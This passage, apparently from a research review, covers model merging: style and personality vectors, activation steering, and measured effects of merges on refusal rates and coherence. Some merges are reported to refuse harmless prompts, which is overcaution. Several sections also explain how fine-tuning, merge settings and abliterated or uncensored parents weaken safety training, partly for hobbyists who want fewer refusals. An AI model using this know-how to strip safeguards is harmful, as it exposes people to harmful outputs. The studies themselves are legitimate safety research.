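Subtracting one model's weights from those of another with the same ancestor cancels out whatever both models learned. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the ancestor, 0.53 in a rude model and 0.51 in a polite one. Subtracting the polite model's weight from the rude model's gives +0.02, which leaves out the change they share. Training raised the weight in both models, so subtracting the polite model's change from the ancestor instead gives 0.49 and undoes some of the shared training along with the politeness.

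Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the opposing answers and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. They covered five styles. They measured length in tokens, vocabulary difficulty in syllables, and sentence complexity by the distance between grammatically related words, and they used classifiers to measure sentiment and politeness.

Blending the two models in a pair changed the style almost linearly. The concise model averaged 39 tokens per answer and the verbose one 203, so an even blend would average 121 if the change were perfectly linear. Actual lengths typically differed from the linear prediction by about 19 tokens, or 12% of the gap between the two models, including at settings beyond both parents. For vocabulary and sentence complexity, the typical difference was about 4%. Stating the desired intensity as a number in the prompt was much less accurate for every style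 except sentiment, although that test used a different version of the model.

They then added the style vectors to Qwen's official instruct model, which had not been used in the style training. Per unit of coefficient, the length vector had 1.2 times its original effect on chat answers, the politeness vector 0.7 times and the sentiment vector 0.35 times. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to the starting point, since a neutral model has less room to shift than one that starts at the opposite extreme. Vectors from English training also changed the length and sentence complexity of Chinese answers.

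Pairs of styles combined well. When Wang and colleagues varied two coefficients at once, the measured style changed in proportion to both. But the styles weren't independent. Training the model to be rude also made it use shorter words and made it more negative, by about half as much as training it directly for negativity. They reported the six least related pairs in their main results and the other four, in which each coefficient affected both styles more, in an appendix. Creating a blunt but cheerful character would mean combining two of the most closely related styles.

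Some styles also scored lower on answer quality. A judge model instructed to ignore length, vocabulary and sentence structure gave the polite fine-tune 0.95 out of 1 and the rude one 0.73. Merging didn't cause the rude model's low score, because it is one of the parent models. Rudeness may make answers less helpful, or the judge may have marked them down for their tone alone.

The politeness classifier rated a model trained to be rude as almost exactly neutral, so it is missing most of what a person would notice. Its scale runs from 0 (polite) to 3 (not polite), with 2 as neutral. The polite model averaged 1.85 and the rude model 2.07. A straight line on this scale is therefore weaker evidence than a straight line in token counts.

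*Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) had already used pairs of models trained toward opposite extremes of an attribute. One setting controlled the position between the two extremes, and another controlled each attribute's share of the blend. Hobbyists rarely have such pairs. A downloaded role-play model doesn't come with a matching model trained on the same scenes in a flat voice, so they can only measure how it differs from the model it was fine-tuned from, and that difference includes everything else it learned.

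### Combining traits in the running model instead

Some researchers argue for leaving the weights unchanged and combining traits in the activations, the signals inside the model while it runs. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern of numbers to those signals at one or more layers as the model writes. *BILLY* (2025) describes steering as lighter, easier to interpret and more finely controllable than merging.

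In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) argue that merging weights often degrades a model when the tasks conflict, and that steering lets a user adjust each trait during use. But steering can also cause interference, because a pattern found for one trait in an unmodified model may no longer fit once the pattern for another trait has changed the signals in an earlier layer. They therefore find the patterns in sequence, training each one on signals that already include the earlier changes at random strengths.

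In one test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, researchers tried to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness all at once. GPT-4 scored the traits from 1 to 5.

| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Patterns found separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Patterns found in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

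Finding the patterns in sequence clearly helped, though perplexity still rose by 46%. Hoppe and colleagues compared their method with simpler steering and with a model trained on preferred and rejected replies. They never tested a merged model, so the experiment doesn't show that steering beats merging. To support their claim that merging degrades models, they cite a 2021 paper about why fine-tuning works, not about merging. A direct comparison would be easy to run, since Hoppe's group and Sun's used the same Big5-Chat dialogues and closely related Llama models.

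*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of how strong steering can be. On a set of situational questions, the steered Llama model averaged 9.60 and a fine-tuned one 9.61. Feng, Zhao and colleagues also found that the patterns for opposite ends of a trait, such as outgoing and solitary, point in strongly opposed directions, whereas Sun and colleagues found that even opposite traits overlap in the weights.

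Differences in measurement could account for much of why personality traits seem to separate more cleanly in activations than in weights. Feng and colleagues computed each activation pattern as the difference between replies that express a trait and replies that suppress it, which cancels whatever the two have in common. Sun and colleagues measured each fine-tune from the original model, so any changes the fine-tunes share remain. Subtracting one fine-tune from its opposite, as in style arithmetic, removes the same kind of overlap from the weights.

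Researchers also disagree about how independent the activation patterns are. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites both reports that the patterns are nearly at right angles to one another and a finding that the Big Five patterns depend on one another. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found such patterns useful for detecting traits but unreliable for producing them, because explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode the patterns. That would be a serious drawback in role-play, where nearly every chat begins with a character description.

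Fine-tuning may also produce characters that steering can't. Feng and colleagues derived their steering patterns from a model's replies to prompts asking for each trait. At double strength, their pattern for self-interest raised that trait only from 7.7 to 20.8 out of 100, which they attributed to the model's safety training. The low-agreeableness fine-tune, by contrast, readily became selfish. The experiments used different models and scales, so this is only suggestive, but it gives someone creating a convincing villain some reason to change the model's weights rather than steer it.

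A merge is also more practical because it is an ordinary checkpoint that anyone can download and run, whereas activation steering needs software that alters the model's signals during every reply. The two approaches can be combined. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) finds a pattern for each style, edits the model to express it, and mixes styles such as pessimistic and poetic by adding their patterns.

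### What a model-scored questionnaire can measure

GPT-4o's agreement with human raters makes the questionnaire a reasonable way to rank versions of the same model. If the extraversion score rises with the coefficient across 20 merges, the models' self-descriptions are becoming more extraverted. But the agreement doesn't show that the scale always measures personality. The human raters used the same definitions as GPT-4o, so they might also have given a low score to a model that denied having feelings.

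The larger weakness is that the interview relies on models' descriptions of themselves. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that language models' self-reported traits didn't reliably predict their behaviour in other tasks. Giving a model a persona changed its self-reports as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on what it did. A merged model might therefore describe itself as more outgoing but answer questions exactly as before.

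The questionnaire may also overstate how well prompting works, because asking a model whether it is outgoing after a prompt full of words for "outgoing" tests little more than whether it can repeat the prompt. Replacing the adjectives with a fuller description of the trait, written by ChatGPT, raised Llama's average correlation on the questionnaire from 0.834 to 0.888 but lowered it in the word-use test from 0.289 to 0.194. The best Llama merges reached 0.304 in the word-use test, slightly better than either prompt. On Qwen, however, the adjectives beat every merge in both tests.

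The word-use scores are also flawed, because the formula Sun and colleagues published averages the chosen features without regard to whether each one indicates more or less of the trait. Agreeableness includes both politeness and negative emotion, so gloomy words raise the score just as courteous ones do. This could be one reason all the correlations in this test are low.

Questions about situations come closer to testing behaviour. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a person walking home who sees children throwing rocks at a small, tied-up dog. The model writes what it would do, and a scorer judges the trait from the answer. On these tests, steering beat a strong personality prompt in 11 of 14 models, and combining the two beat either alone in 13. An earlier study with a similar method had found prompting better, so the ranking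 depends heavily on how carefully researchers tune the steering strength.

Blas and colleagues also found that steering one trait changed others, in combinations that psychologists don't expect in people. Merges may have the same side effects. Sun and colleagues' tables cover only the intended trait for each vector, so they can't show whether, for example, the high-extraversion model also became less conscientious.

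### Makers' claims about voice

These experiments make some of the claims on role-play model pages more believable. Gryphe credited the prose of MythoMix to one parent, Huginn, and the Beethoven merge shows that adding a parent's changes can give another character that parent's manner of speaking. But the experiments with personality vectors and style arithmetic don't test the qualities most makers mean by voice, such as vivid narration, distinct characters and good dialogue; a dull narrator could have the same Big Five scores as a gripping one.

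The experiments also cast doubt on claims that parents with small shares noticeably affect a merged model's personality. At full strength, the high-extraversion vector raised the Llama model's score by 1.68 points. The companion model Samantha had a 6.67% share of the twelve-parent merge. If the effect is proportional, a parent like the high-extraversion vector would add about 0.11 points at that share, which few users would notice in conversation. This estimate doesn't account for whatever the merge's sign vote discards.

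Narrower claims are easier to check. The maker of MythoMist wanted fewer uses of "ministrations" and similar words, which anyone can count in a few hundred replies from the blend and from each parent. Testing ABX-AI's hope for "more original conversations" would require readers to compare replies without knowing which model wrote them.

Either test should include the main parent model, prompted with a good description of the desired voice. Prompts did better than merges on the five-trait questionnaire, and Amy's warmth in the miquliz conversations came mostly from her prompt. If the prompted parent sounds as good as the merge, the merge hasn't added much to the voice.

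## Whether the blend refuses or complies

Compliance is easier to measure than voice because it can be measured by counting refusals. If merging blended behaviour in the same proportions as weights, an even blend of one parent that refuses 90% of requests and another that refuses 10% would refuse 50%. In published tests, merged models usually have refusal rates between those of their parents but rarely at the midpoint, and a few have rates outside the parents' range.

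Most of these tests come from safety researchers, who want a merged model to keep refusing harmful requests. Role-play hobbyists often want fewer refusals, but the same measurements are useful to them too.

### An instruct parent and a specialist parent

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, sent 1,733 unsafe prompts to several merged models and their parents. They used Llama Guard 2, a Meta model, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe. The alignment score is the percentage of replies classified as safe. They treat these replies as refusals, though an evasive or garbled reply can also be safe.

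They merged Mistral's 7B instruct model with MAmmoTH-2, a science and mathematics model, and Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical one.

| Alignment score | Mistral and MAmmoTH-2 | Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct parent | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Specialist parent | 64.8 | 48.3 |
| Midpoint of the parents | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| TIES, best settings from a grid search | 72.7 | 89.3 |
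| DARE-TIES, same search | 72.9 | 89.3 |
| SLERP, same search | 75.1 | 82.3 |

The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", fits the first pair, whose three merges all scored below the midpoint. But OpenBioLLM's merges all scored well above the midpoint, even though it was much less aligned than MAmmoTH-2.

The midpoint between the parents' scores is only a rough basis for comparison, because Hammoud and colleagues picked the settings that gave the best accuracy in the specialist's subject, and those settings didn't necessarily give the parents equal shares. If Llama 3 supplied 80% of a merge, for example, a score of 88 would be exactly proportional.

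The choice of coefficients mattered as much as the choice of method. When an evolutionary search chose the coefficients using only questions about the specialist's subject, the TIES merge of the first pair scored 61.6, lower than either parent. When the mathematics model WizardMath was added as a third parent, two of the automatically tuned merges scored 49.1 and 48.3, while the parents scored 91.6, 80.0 and 65.0. Song and Zheng warn that merged models can show unsafe behaviour that none of their parents show, and these merges answered more harmful requests than any parent.

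One possible cause is the choice of base model, as in the SniffyOtter recipe. Hammoud and colleagues used Mistral's instruct model as the base. If the two specialists descend from the pre-trained model, their task vectors partly reverse Mistral's instruction training. Under plain addition with both coefficients at 0.7, the instruct model's weights would have a coefficient of 1 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the merge would subtract some of the training that taught Mistral to refuse. TIES and DARE-TIES complicate this arithmetic, and Hammoud and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

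Hammoud and colleagues then had the search also reward candidates for reproducing the parents' refusals. Alignment scores for merges of the second pair rose to between 90.7 and 96.1, with biology accuracy almost unchanged, but scores for the first pair rose only to about 78 with the evolutionary search. In one comparison without safety data, replacing the computer-generated biology questions with real ones raised the alignment score from 79.8 to 89.7. A search can therefore change refusals considerably even when it doesn't reward them, and the same could easily happen when a hobbyist adjusts a blend for its prose.

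### A parent that refuses and a parent that classifies

Choudhary and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in July 2026 with two fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT, Google's one-billion-parameter instruct model. They trained the first on WildJailbreak, about 262,000 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, including deceptively worded ones. They trained the second to grade the harmfulness of prompts on a four-level scale, using about 9,000 medical prompts from CARES. They merged the two in equal shares.

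| Model | Refuses harmful prompts | Answers harmless prompts | Grades harm correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 28.7% | 92.9% | 0.3% |
| Refusing parent | 88.0% | 73.8% | 0.8% |
| Classifying parent | 0.8% | 100.0% | 77.0% |
| Linear merge | 81.1% | 81.0% | 12.7% |
| SLERP merge | 81.2% | 80.5% | 12.9% |
| TIES merge | 82.2% | 74.3% | 0.6% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 85.3% | 72.9% | 0.8% |

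A proportional blend would have refused 44.4% of the harmful prompts. The merges refused 81% to 85%, nearly as many as the refusing parent. Classification almost disappeared, and even the best merge scored below the 25% that random guessing among four grades would give. The merges probably refused or answered many prompts instead of giving a grade, which would also explain the original Gemma's score of 0.3%.

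The merges also refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original Gemma. A role-play model with this problem would refuse ordinary scenes because they contain a knife or a villain.

However, the classifying parent isn't an uncensored model. It almost never refuses harmful prompts, presumably because it responds with a grade, which doesn't help the person who asked. Although refusal survived averaging with this model, it might not survive averaging with one trained to carry out harmful requests.

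### Unequal task vectors

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the difference in length between the parents' task vectors. In every layer, the refusing parent's vector was four to five times as long as the classifying parent's. The two vectors were nearly at right angles, so they didn't simply cancel each other.

Size is a convincing explanation for TIES and DARE-TIES, whose sign vote favours larger changes. When the parents' signs conflicted, the refusing parent's sign was kept 73.5% of the time. Size is a weaker explanation for plain averaging, which adds half of each task vector regardless of the other's length. Grading may need the full classifying vector and fail at half strength even without a second parent. Or the refusal training may prevent grading, because a model that has declined a prompt doesn't go on to grade it. Adding half of the classifying vector alone to the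 original Gemma would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that model.

The researchers checked whether the difference in training data was responsible by retraining the refusing parent on 9,000 examples, to match the classifying parent, and repeating the merges.

| Rerun with equal data | Refuses harmful prompts | Answers harmless prompts | Grades harm correctly |
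|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing parent | 77.0% | 69.1% | 0.4% |
| Linear and SLERP merges | 58.8% | 81.9% | 10.5% |
| TIES merge | 69.2% | 79.1% | 0.4% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 29.2% | 92.4% | 20.0% |

Trained on less data, the refusing parent had about one-fortieth as many large weight changes. Refusals fell in every merge, as the size explanation predicts. But the linear merge, which simply averages the weights, still refused far more than the proportional 38.9%, and its classification got slightly worse.

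The DARE-TIES merge changed most. It refused 29.2% of harmful prompts and answered 92.4% of harmless ones, almost the same rates as the original Gemma. It had apparently lost nearly all the effect of the added refusal training, while keeping some ability to grade. Because DARE is random, another run might give different figures.

The rerun does not settle the main question, because the retrained parent was also worse at refusing, scoring 77% instead of 88%. Its merges may have refused less reliably because the weight changes were smaller or because the parent was less thoroughly trained. Choudhary and colleagues suggest rescaling the original task vectors to equal length before merging, which would change the sizes without retraining either model. They leave that experiment, and merging the models in unequal shares, to future work.

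The researchers also looked for the damage inside the network. Gemma has 104 attention heads, small units that each gather information from earlier in the text. For each model, they searched for the smallest set of heads that preserved its performance when they replaced the output of each remaining head with an average. The classifying parent needed 76 heads and the refusing parent needed 63, and 46 heads were in both sets.

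Which heads a merge relies on is a poor guide to what it can do. The linear merge still needed 14 of the 17 heads that only the refusing parent needed, compared with 13 of the 30 that only the classifying parent needed. These counts could explain the linear merge's behavior, but not that of the DARE-TIES merge, which needed only five of the 17 refusal heads yet refused more often than any other merge. It also needed 18 of the 30 classification heads but could hardly classify at all. The search found only one workable set of heads per model, and others may exist.

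### Bringing refusals back

Fine-tuning often weakens refusals by accident, even when the new examples are harmless. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tried to reverse this in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* by merging the fine-tuned model with the instruct model it came from. Because the fine-tuned model started from the instruct model, the merge is a weaker version of the same fine-tuning.

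The clearest case was Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. The original model gave no harmful replies to 520 harmful instructions, while the fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to 30.06% of them. Linear merging reduced this to 0.32%. The merged model scored 0.574 for the similarity of its medical answers to real doctors' replies, about the same as the fine-tuned model's 0.571 and higher than the original's 0.524.

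A proportional blend couldn't have produced this result. Even with the fine-tuned model's share at 10%, the smallest Farn and colleagues tried, a proportional blend would have left about 3% of replies harmful. Refusals evidently recovered much faster than the medical style faded.

In the same test, 5.8% of replies were still harmful after merging with SLERP, and 5.6% after merging with DARE. SLERP barely differs from averaging when the models are so closely related, so the gap between 0.32% for averaging and 5.8% for SLERP probably reflects the share of each parent in the blend, which Farn and colleagues chose separately for each method according to medical performance. Merging also restored much of Llama's lost ability to follow explicit instructions. All of the fine-tuning data was harmless, though, so the results may not apply to deliberately uncensored parent models.

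*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) presents MergeAlign, a method that restored refusals by adding the full task vectors of a medical model and Meta's instruct model to the pre-trained Llama 3 8B. On 659 prompts written to provoke harmful replies, the medical model gave safe answers 29.7% of the time, the instruct model 98.8% and the merged model 98.3%. The merged model averaged 61.3 on medical benchmarks, about the same as the medical model's 61.4. When asked how to make a walkway slippery, the medical model listed methods, while the merged model warned that people could fall.

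In uneven SLERP merges of the same parents, the refusing parent (the instruct model) again had more influence than its share. With a 30% share for the instruct model, the merge gave safe answers 79.4% of the time, while a proportional blend would have done so 50.5% of the time. With a 70% share, the merge gave safe answers 88.5% of the time, compared with 78.1% for a proportional blend.

Layer position also seemed to matter. Their best SLERP merge took the first and last layers from the instruct model and moved gradually to the medical model in the middle, a little like Red-Rosie's layout. It scored 92.3%, although the instruct model's share averaged only about 50% across all layers. The comparison suggests that the outer layers contribute more to refusals, but it comes from one pair of models, and the reverse layout would be a useful control.

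According to Thakkar and colleagues, using MergeAlign to merge Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's mathematics model, with an instruct model made it worse at mathematics and less safe. The same method made Qwen's coding model safer with little effect on its coding. Merging with a model that refuses harmful requests doesn't help if the merge damages the resulting model more generally.

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) changes only some layers. For each layer, it estimates the direction of safety training from the difference between an instruct model and its pre-trained ancestor. If the fine-tuning's changes to the layer align too little with this direction, it blends the layer with one from a model trained on safe replies to harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies on one test after fine-tuning on school mathematics. The whole-model column is the paper's version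 of the approach that Farn and colleagues used.

| Model | Original instruct model | After fine-tuning | Whole-model merge | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 17.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 10.1 |

SafeMERGE left three of the four models safer than they were before fine-tuning. Its additional parent had extra training on safe replies, so the method does more than restore the safety that fine-tuning removed. A fairer test of whether selecting layers helps would give the whole-model merge the same additional parent.

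Djuhera and colleagues also tried choosing layers by how far their weights had moved instead of by direction. With Llama 3.1, 17.4% of replies were still harmful, and mathematics accuracy fell from 78.2% to 42.1%. SafeMERGE, which uses direction, kept accuracy at 78.5%. In this experiment, the direction of a change was a much better indicator of lost refusals than its size.

### Between a base model and its instruct model

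The studies above compare a few blends per pair. A sweep makes many merges of the same two models, increasing one parent's share in small steps. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this with pre-trained models and the instruct models made from them. They tested safety with ToxiGen, a collection of text about hateful language, and instruction-following with IFEval. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B:

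| Instruct model's share | ToxiGen safety score | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.2 | 19.4 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 55.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 76.2 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 77.1 |

At 90% instruct model, the merge followed instructions almost as well as the instruct model but lost about two thirds of that model's safety advantage over the base model. At the same share, the Qwen2.5 7B merge lost the whole advantage, scoring 58.1 on safety, compared with 60.3 for the base model and 82.8 for the instruct model.

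But ToxiGen doesn't measure refusals. Gemma's score also stayed at 43.2 for shares of 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%, which suggests that the model gave much the same answers throughout. A test with this kind of floor can hide gradual changes.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) did count refusals and found a different pattern. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, they moved in steps from the pre-trained Llama 2 7B to its chat version and sent each blend 80 harmful requests. The refusal rate stayed level near the chat model when they used its usual chat template. They counted refusals by having a program look for typical phrases, which can mislead. The pre-trained model sometimes repeated the chat model's standing instructions, which the program counted as a refusal.

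Peng and colleagues then moved the weights of four instruct models in random directions instead of towards another model. Each model kept refusing up to a certain distance, after which its refusals dropped sharply. They call the region where the model still refuses a safety basin. Test scores in subjects such as mathematics and history fell gradually as the weights moved away. Fine-tuning on harmful examples took Llama 2 out of the basin, but adding safe examples to the training kept it inside.

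A basin would explain why an aligned parent often has more influence than its share of the blend. If fine-tuning has accidentally taken a model just beyond the edge, averaging it with its instruct parent may bring it back inside and restore almost all of its refusals. Farn and colleagues' medical merge behaved this way, although nobody mapped the basin around that model.

How far a model's weights can move before its refusals weaken depends on the direction. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 90% with random noise of standard deviation 0.003 added to every weight. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes weights by less than that, yet it can weaken refusals considerably. Because a small change in certain directions can weaken refusals more than a larger random one, the distance between two parents'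 weights won't predict whether their blend refuses.

Blending with a base model can also increase refusals, according to *DeLERP* (2025), a Hugging Face post about a new merge method. DeLERP averages the directions of two weight tensors and gives the result the length of the longer one. The test merge of Mistral Nemo was 99.9% instruct model and 0.1% base model, so its tensors' directions hardly differed from the instruct model's, but any tensor that was longer in the base model got the base model's full length. On a public leaderboard, the merge scored 4.5 out of 10 for willingness, compared with 5.5 for the instruct model, while its writing score rose from 33.1 to 37.0.

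The willingness score also falls when a model departs from its instructions, so refusals may not explain the whole drop. The result comes from one merge on one leaderboard, but it is interesting for people who make role-play models because the merge improved the writing score and reduced willingness without adding a second character.

### Two compliant parents and a blend that refused

Hobbyists have reported a stranger outcome than any in these papers, in which merging two models that comply with a request produces one that refuses it. *Refusals triggered via SLERP*, by Naphula, describes an even merge of two 24-billion-parameter models, Dolphin Mistral Venice Edition and Fallen Mistral. Both parents complied with a test request that explicitly gave them the option to decline. The merged model answered, "I cannot assist with or encourage", and Naphula decided not to release it.

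Naphula added that a second merge, Morax, confirmed the effect. Naphula thought the effect might explain why an earlier blend, BlackDolphin, refused more often than BlackSheep or Dolphin Venice. BlackSheep's creator said in the discussion that BlackSheep came from editing weights, not from fine-tuning, so BlackDolphin may have combined two ways of suppressing refusals.

This is an anecdote about one test request. The discussion doesn't include a refusal rate for any of the models or the number of times Naphula repeated the test, and models can answer the same request differently each time. Naphula blamed SLERP but suspected that other methods would have the same effect. Plain averaging almost certainly would if the models are closely related.

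A second report concerns Slimaki 24B v1.2, another of Naphula's merges. Featherless' *Slimaki 24B v1.2* (2026) page, which dates the model to 23 April 2026, advertises "zero refusals". But according to a discussion on Hugging Face's *Naphula/Slimaki-24B-v1.2* page, the model gave intelligent, uncensored answers to some requests, while other sensitive prompts produced refusals, shortened replies or endless loops of stray tags.

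A reply in the discussion suggests that the merge combined parents from four versions of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, and that the oldest version's weights differ greatly in magnitude from those of the later ones. If so, the loops and short replies are probably signs of damage from the merge rather than a return of safety training. Counting refusals by searching for set phrases would miss these replies, which might be how a model like this gets a reputation for never refusing.

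### A hypothesis and how to test it

The refusals in Naphula's first merge could have come from the parents' common ancestor. If each parent is the ancestor plus an edit that suppresses refusals, and the edits work differently, an even merge contains only half of each edit. That may not be enough to suppress the ancestor's refusals.

Halving the edits is not enough by itself to make the merge refuse. If the strength of the refusal signal depended linearly on the weights, merging two parents with a signal of zero would also give a signal of zero. But signals in a network pass through several stages, whose effects can multiply. For example, if one stage, with weight $u$, detects a harmful request and another, with weight $v$, turns the detection into a refusal, the signal is $r = uv$.

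| Model | $u$ | $v$ | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First parent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second parent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Even merge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both parents block the signal, but at different stages, and the merge restores a quarter of it. If a signal of 0.2 is enough to trigger a refusal, the merged model refuses although neither parent does. If both parents had blocked the signal at the same stage, the merge would block it too. The Slimaki discussion mentions a possible example of this, a 12-billion-parameter merge called Morbid Miasma whose parents were all abliterated. One user found it very uncensored, though it sometimes stopped early, apparently more often when writing unsafe text.

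Some research makes the hypothesis plausible. In Farn and colleagues' experiment, refusals returned when the merge weakened the fine-tuning that had reduced them, and Peng and colleagues found that a small change in the weights can abruptly change whether a model refuses. Neither study merged two models uncensored in different ways.

A proper test needs two compliant parents with a confirmed common ancestor. A researcher would compare the ancestor, both parents, an equal merge of the parents, and two models that each contain one parent's changes at half strength. All six should answer the same few hundred harmful and harmless requests several times, and the researcher should count garbled and unusually short replies separately from refusals.

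If the half-strength models refuse nearly as often as the ancestor, the weakened edits are a good explanation for why the merge refuses. If they comply and the merge still refuses, the cause must be how the two sets of changes interact or something more ordinary, such as a mismatched chat template. Repeating the test with parents that have the same kind of edit would show whether the difference between the edits matters.

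## Whether the blend stays coherent, and how to test it

People tend to use "incoherence" for three different problems in a merged model. The model may lose ability, writing fluent sentences but getting facts, sums or instructions wrong. It may produce broken text, with stray labels, endless repetition or replies that never stop. Or its character may drift, so that a sardonic pirate becomes a polite assistant by the twentieth message, or whenever the conversation turns to a subject such as tax. These problems usually have different causes, and someone who mistakes a faulty stop marker for a clash of personalities may discard a good blend.

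### Lost ability

A merge usually loses ability because the parents' changes conflict, or because the blend applies them at a strength that was not tested in training. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B separately with the mathematics and coding models from the same family. They used five methods and tested reasoning, long texts, hard mathematics and expert knowledge. The merged models mostly scored between their two parents, but below both on hard mathematics. SLERP did best, followed by linear merging and task arithmetic. TIES and DARE-TIES often did worse than both parents.

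Sigrist and Waldis also used probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a property of the text, such as a word's grammatical role, from the signals in a model's last layer. Across more than 160 probing tasks, information about word and sentence structure was often easier to read from a merged model than from either parent, especially in merges with the mathematics model. But a model may not use the information a probe can find. Even for word and sentence structure, where the link was strongest, probe results and benchmark scores correlated at only 0.14 to 0.33. The probes are therefore little evidence that a merged model writes better than its parents.

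Sigrist and Waldis suggest that SLERP did well because it respects the geometry of the weights, but the settings could matter as much. In their TIES merges, Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of each parent's changes and multiplied the result by 0.1. By the formula in their paper, a surviving change enters a two-parent merge at 5% of its strength, so it isn't surprising that these merges performed much like the base model. TIES can leave a model almost unchanged or make it worse than both parents, depending on its settings.

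Data from automerger, a program by Maxime Labonne that merges random pairs of models from the top 20 of a public leaderboard, weakly favour SLERP. A blog post, *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, compares 61 SLERP merges with 49 DARE-TIES merges on four benchmarks. DARE-TIES produced slightly more poor models, and the pattern remained among the 94 merges whose base model appeared with both methods. The post's writer calls the dataset small and not very informative. The dataset is also a weak test of how DARE-TIES resolves conflicts, because the program apparently uses one of the two models as the base, which leaves only the other in the sign vote.

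The strength of a merge can matter more than the method. Lee and colleagues varied the strength of the mathematics-and-coding merge that collapsed in their main test. With a coefficient of 0.3 on the parents' average change, the best of four ordinary methods scored 67.6, compared with 68.0 for the ancestor. At 0.7, all four scored 19 to 33 points below the ancestor. At 1, plain averaging scored 28.8, close to guessing, and its perplexity on ordinary text was about 460,000, compared with 8.6 for the ancestor. An even SLERP blend scored 30.0, so following the arc didn't help. A drop this steep is a good reason to try several strengths, and a perplexity check would detect it in minutes.

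Weakening a merge can also harm it. When Lee and colleagues merged Qwen's coding model with its own instruct version, a very closely related pair, the mean score fell from the ancestor's 68.1 to 39.3. Both parents contain the same long training on code. The default setting halves the average change, so the merge kept that training at only roughly half strength. This probably caused the drop, because a plain average would have kept the training in full.

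Further training can also make a parent model better at its own task but harder to merge. Lee and colleagues trained one small Qwen model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After each had trained on a billion tokens, merging them did no harm. After up to a billion more tokens each, at five times the learning rate, both models were better at predicting their own kind of text, but the merged model scored 20.3 points below their shared ancestor.

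Sun and colleagues provide the closest thing to a safe limit for personality merges. They tested instruction-following with AlpacaEval, which automatically scores answers to instructions. With a single personality vector, the scores held steady up to a coefficient of 2. With five vectors, they fell once the coefficients summed to more than 2. These results don't show that mixing traits caused the drop, because a single vector was never tested above 2 and the limit could be the same in both cases. The limit won't carry over to other parent models. Theirs had only light fine-tuning, whereas the mathematics-and-coding merge collapsed with coefficients that summed to no more than 0.5.

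Multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that a reader would notice at once. Lee and colleagues compared two versions of their repair method. The worse one scored only 1.4 points lower on average across five multiple-choice tests, but 19.2 points lower on school mathematics problems, which require written working, and up to 28.6 points lower on coding. Hitit and colleagues ran all their benchmarks without chat templates, so a merge that mangles its template could have passed every one.

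### Broken text

Broken text often has a mundane cause, and the kind of breakage is a clue to it.

| What the reader sees | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The reply ends with "user", "assistant" or a name | The model and tokenizer disagree about the end-of-turn marker | Rebuild the tokenizer |
| The reply prints parts of the template | Wrong template, or a merge too close to a pre-trained ancestor | Run the parents with the same template, then raise the instruct model's share |
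| A phrase repeats until the length limit | Damaged weights, or a parent that already loops | Test each parent, then change the strength of the merge |
| A good answer runs on and on | A weakened habit of stopping | Raise the instruct model's share |

*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of some of these failures. Given a harmful request, a merged model printed a set of template markers and a long, standing instruction to be helpful and safe, then an apology for not understanding. Given a rude question about the president, it printed the same instruction followed by an insult. Another merged model solved a mathematics problem correctly but repeated the answer many times, which a program that checks only the final answer would not penalise.

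Ma and colleagues blame interference between the parents, but their worst case, a merge of the chat model WizardLM-13B with a coding model, may have lost most of its chat training. They made it with Model Stock, which pulls the merge back towards the common ancestor when the parents' task vectors point in different directions. For two parents whose task vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.1, the formula puts the merge only 18% of the way from the ancestor to the parents' average. The ancestor here was the pre-trained Llama 2, which continues documents and has not been trained to answer questions. Peng and colleagues saw a pre-trained Llama 2 repeat its standing instructions too.

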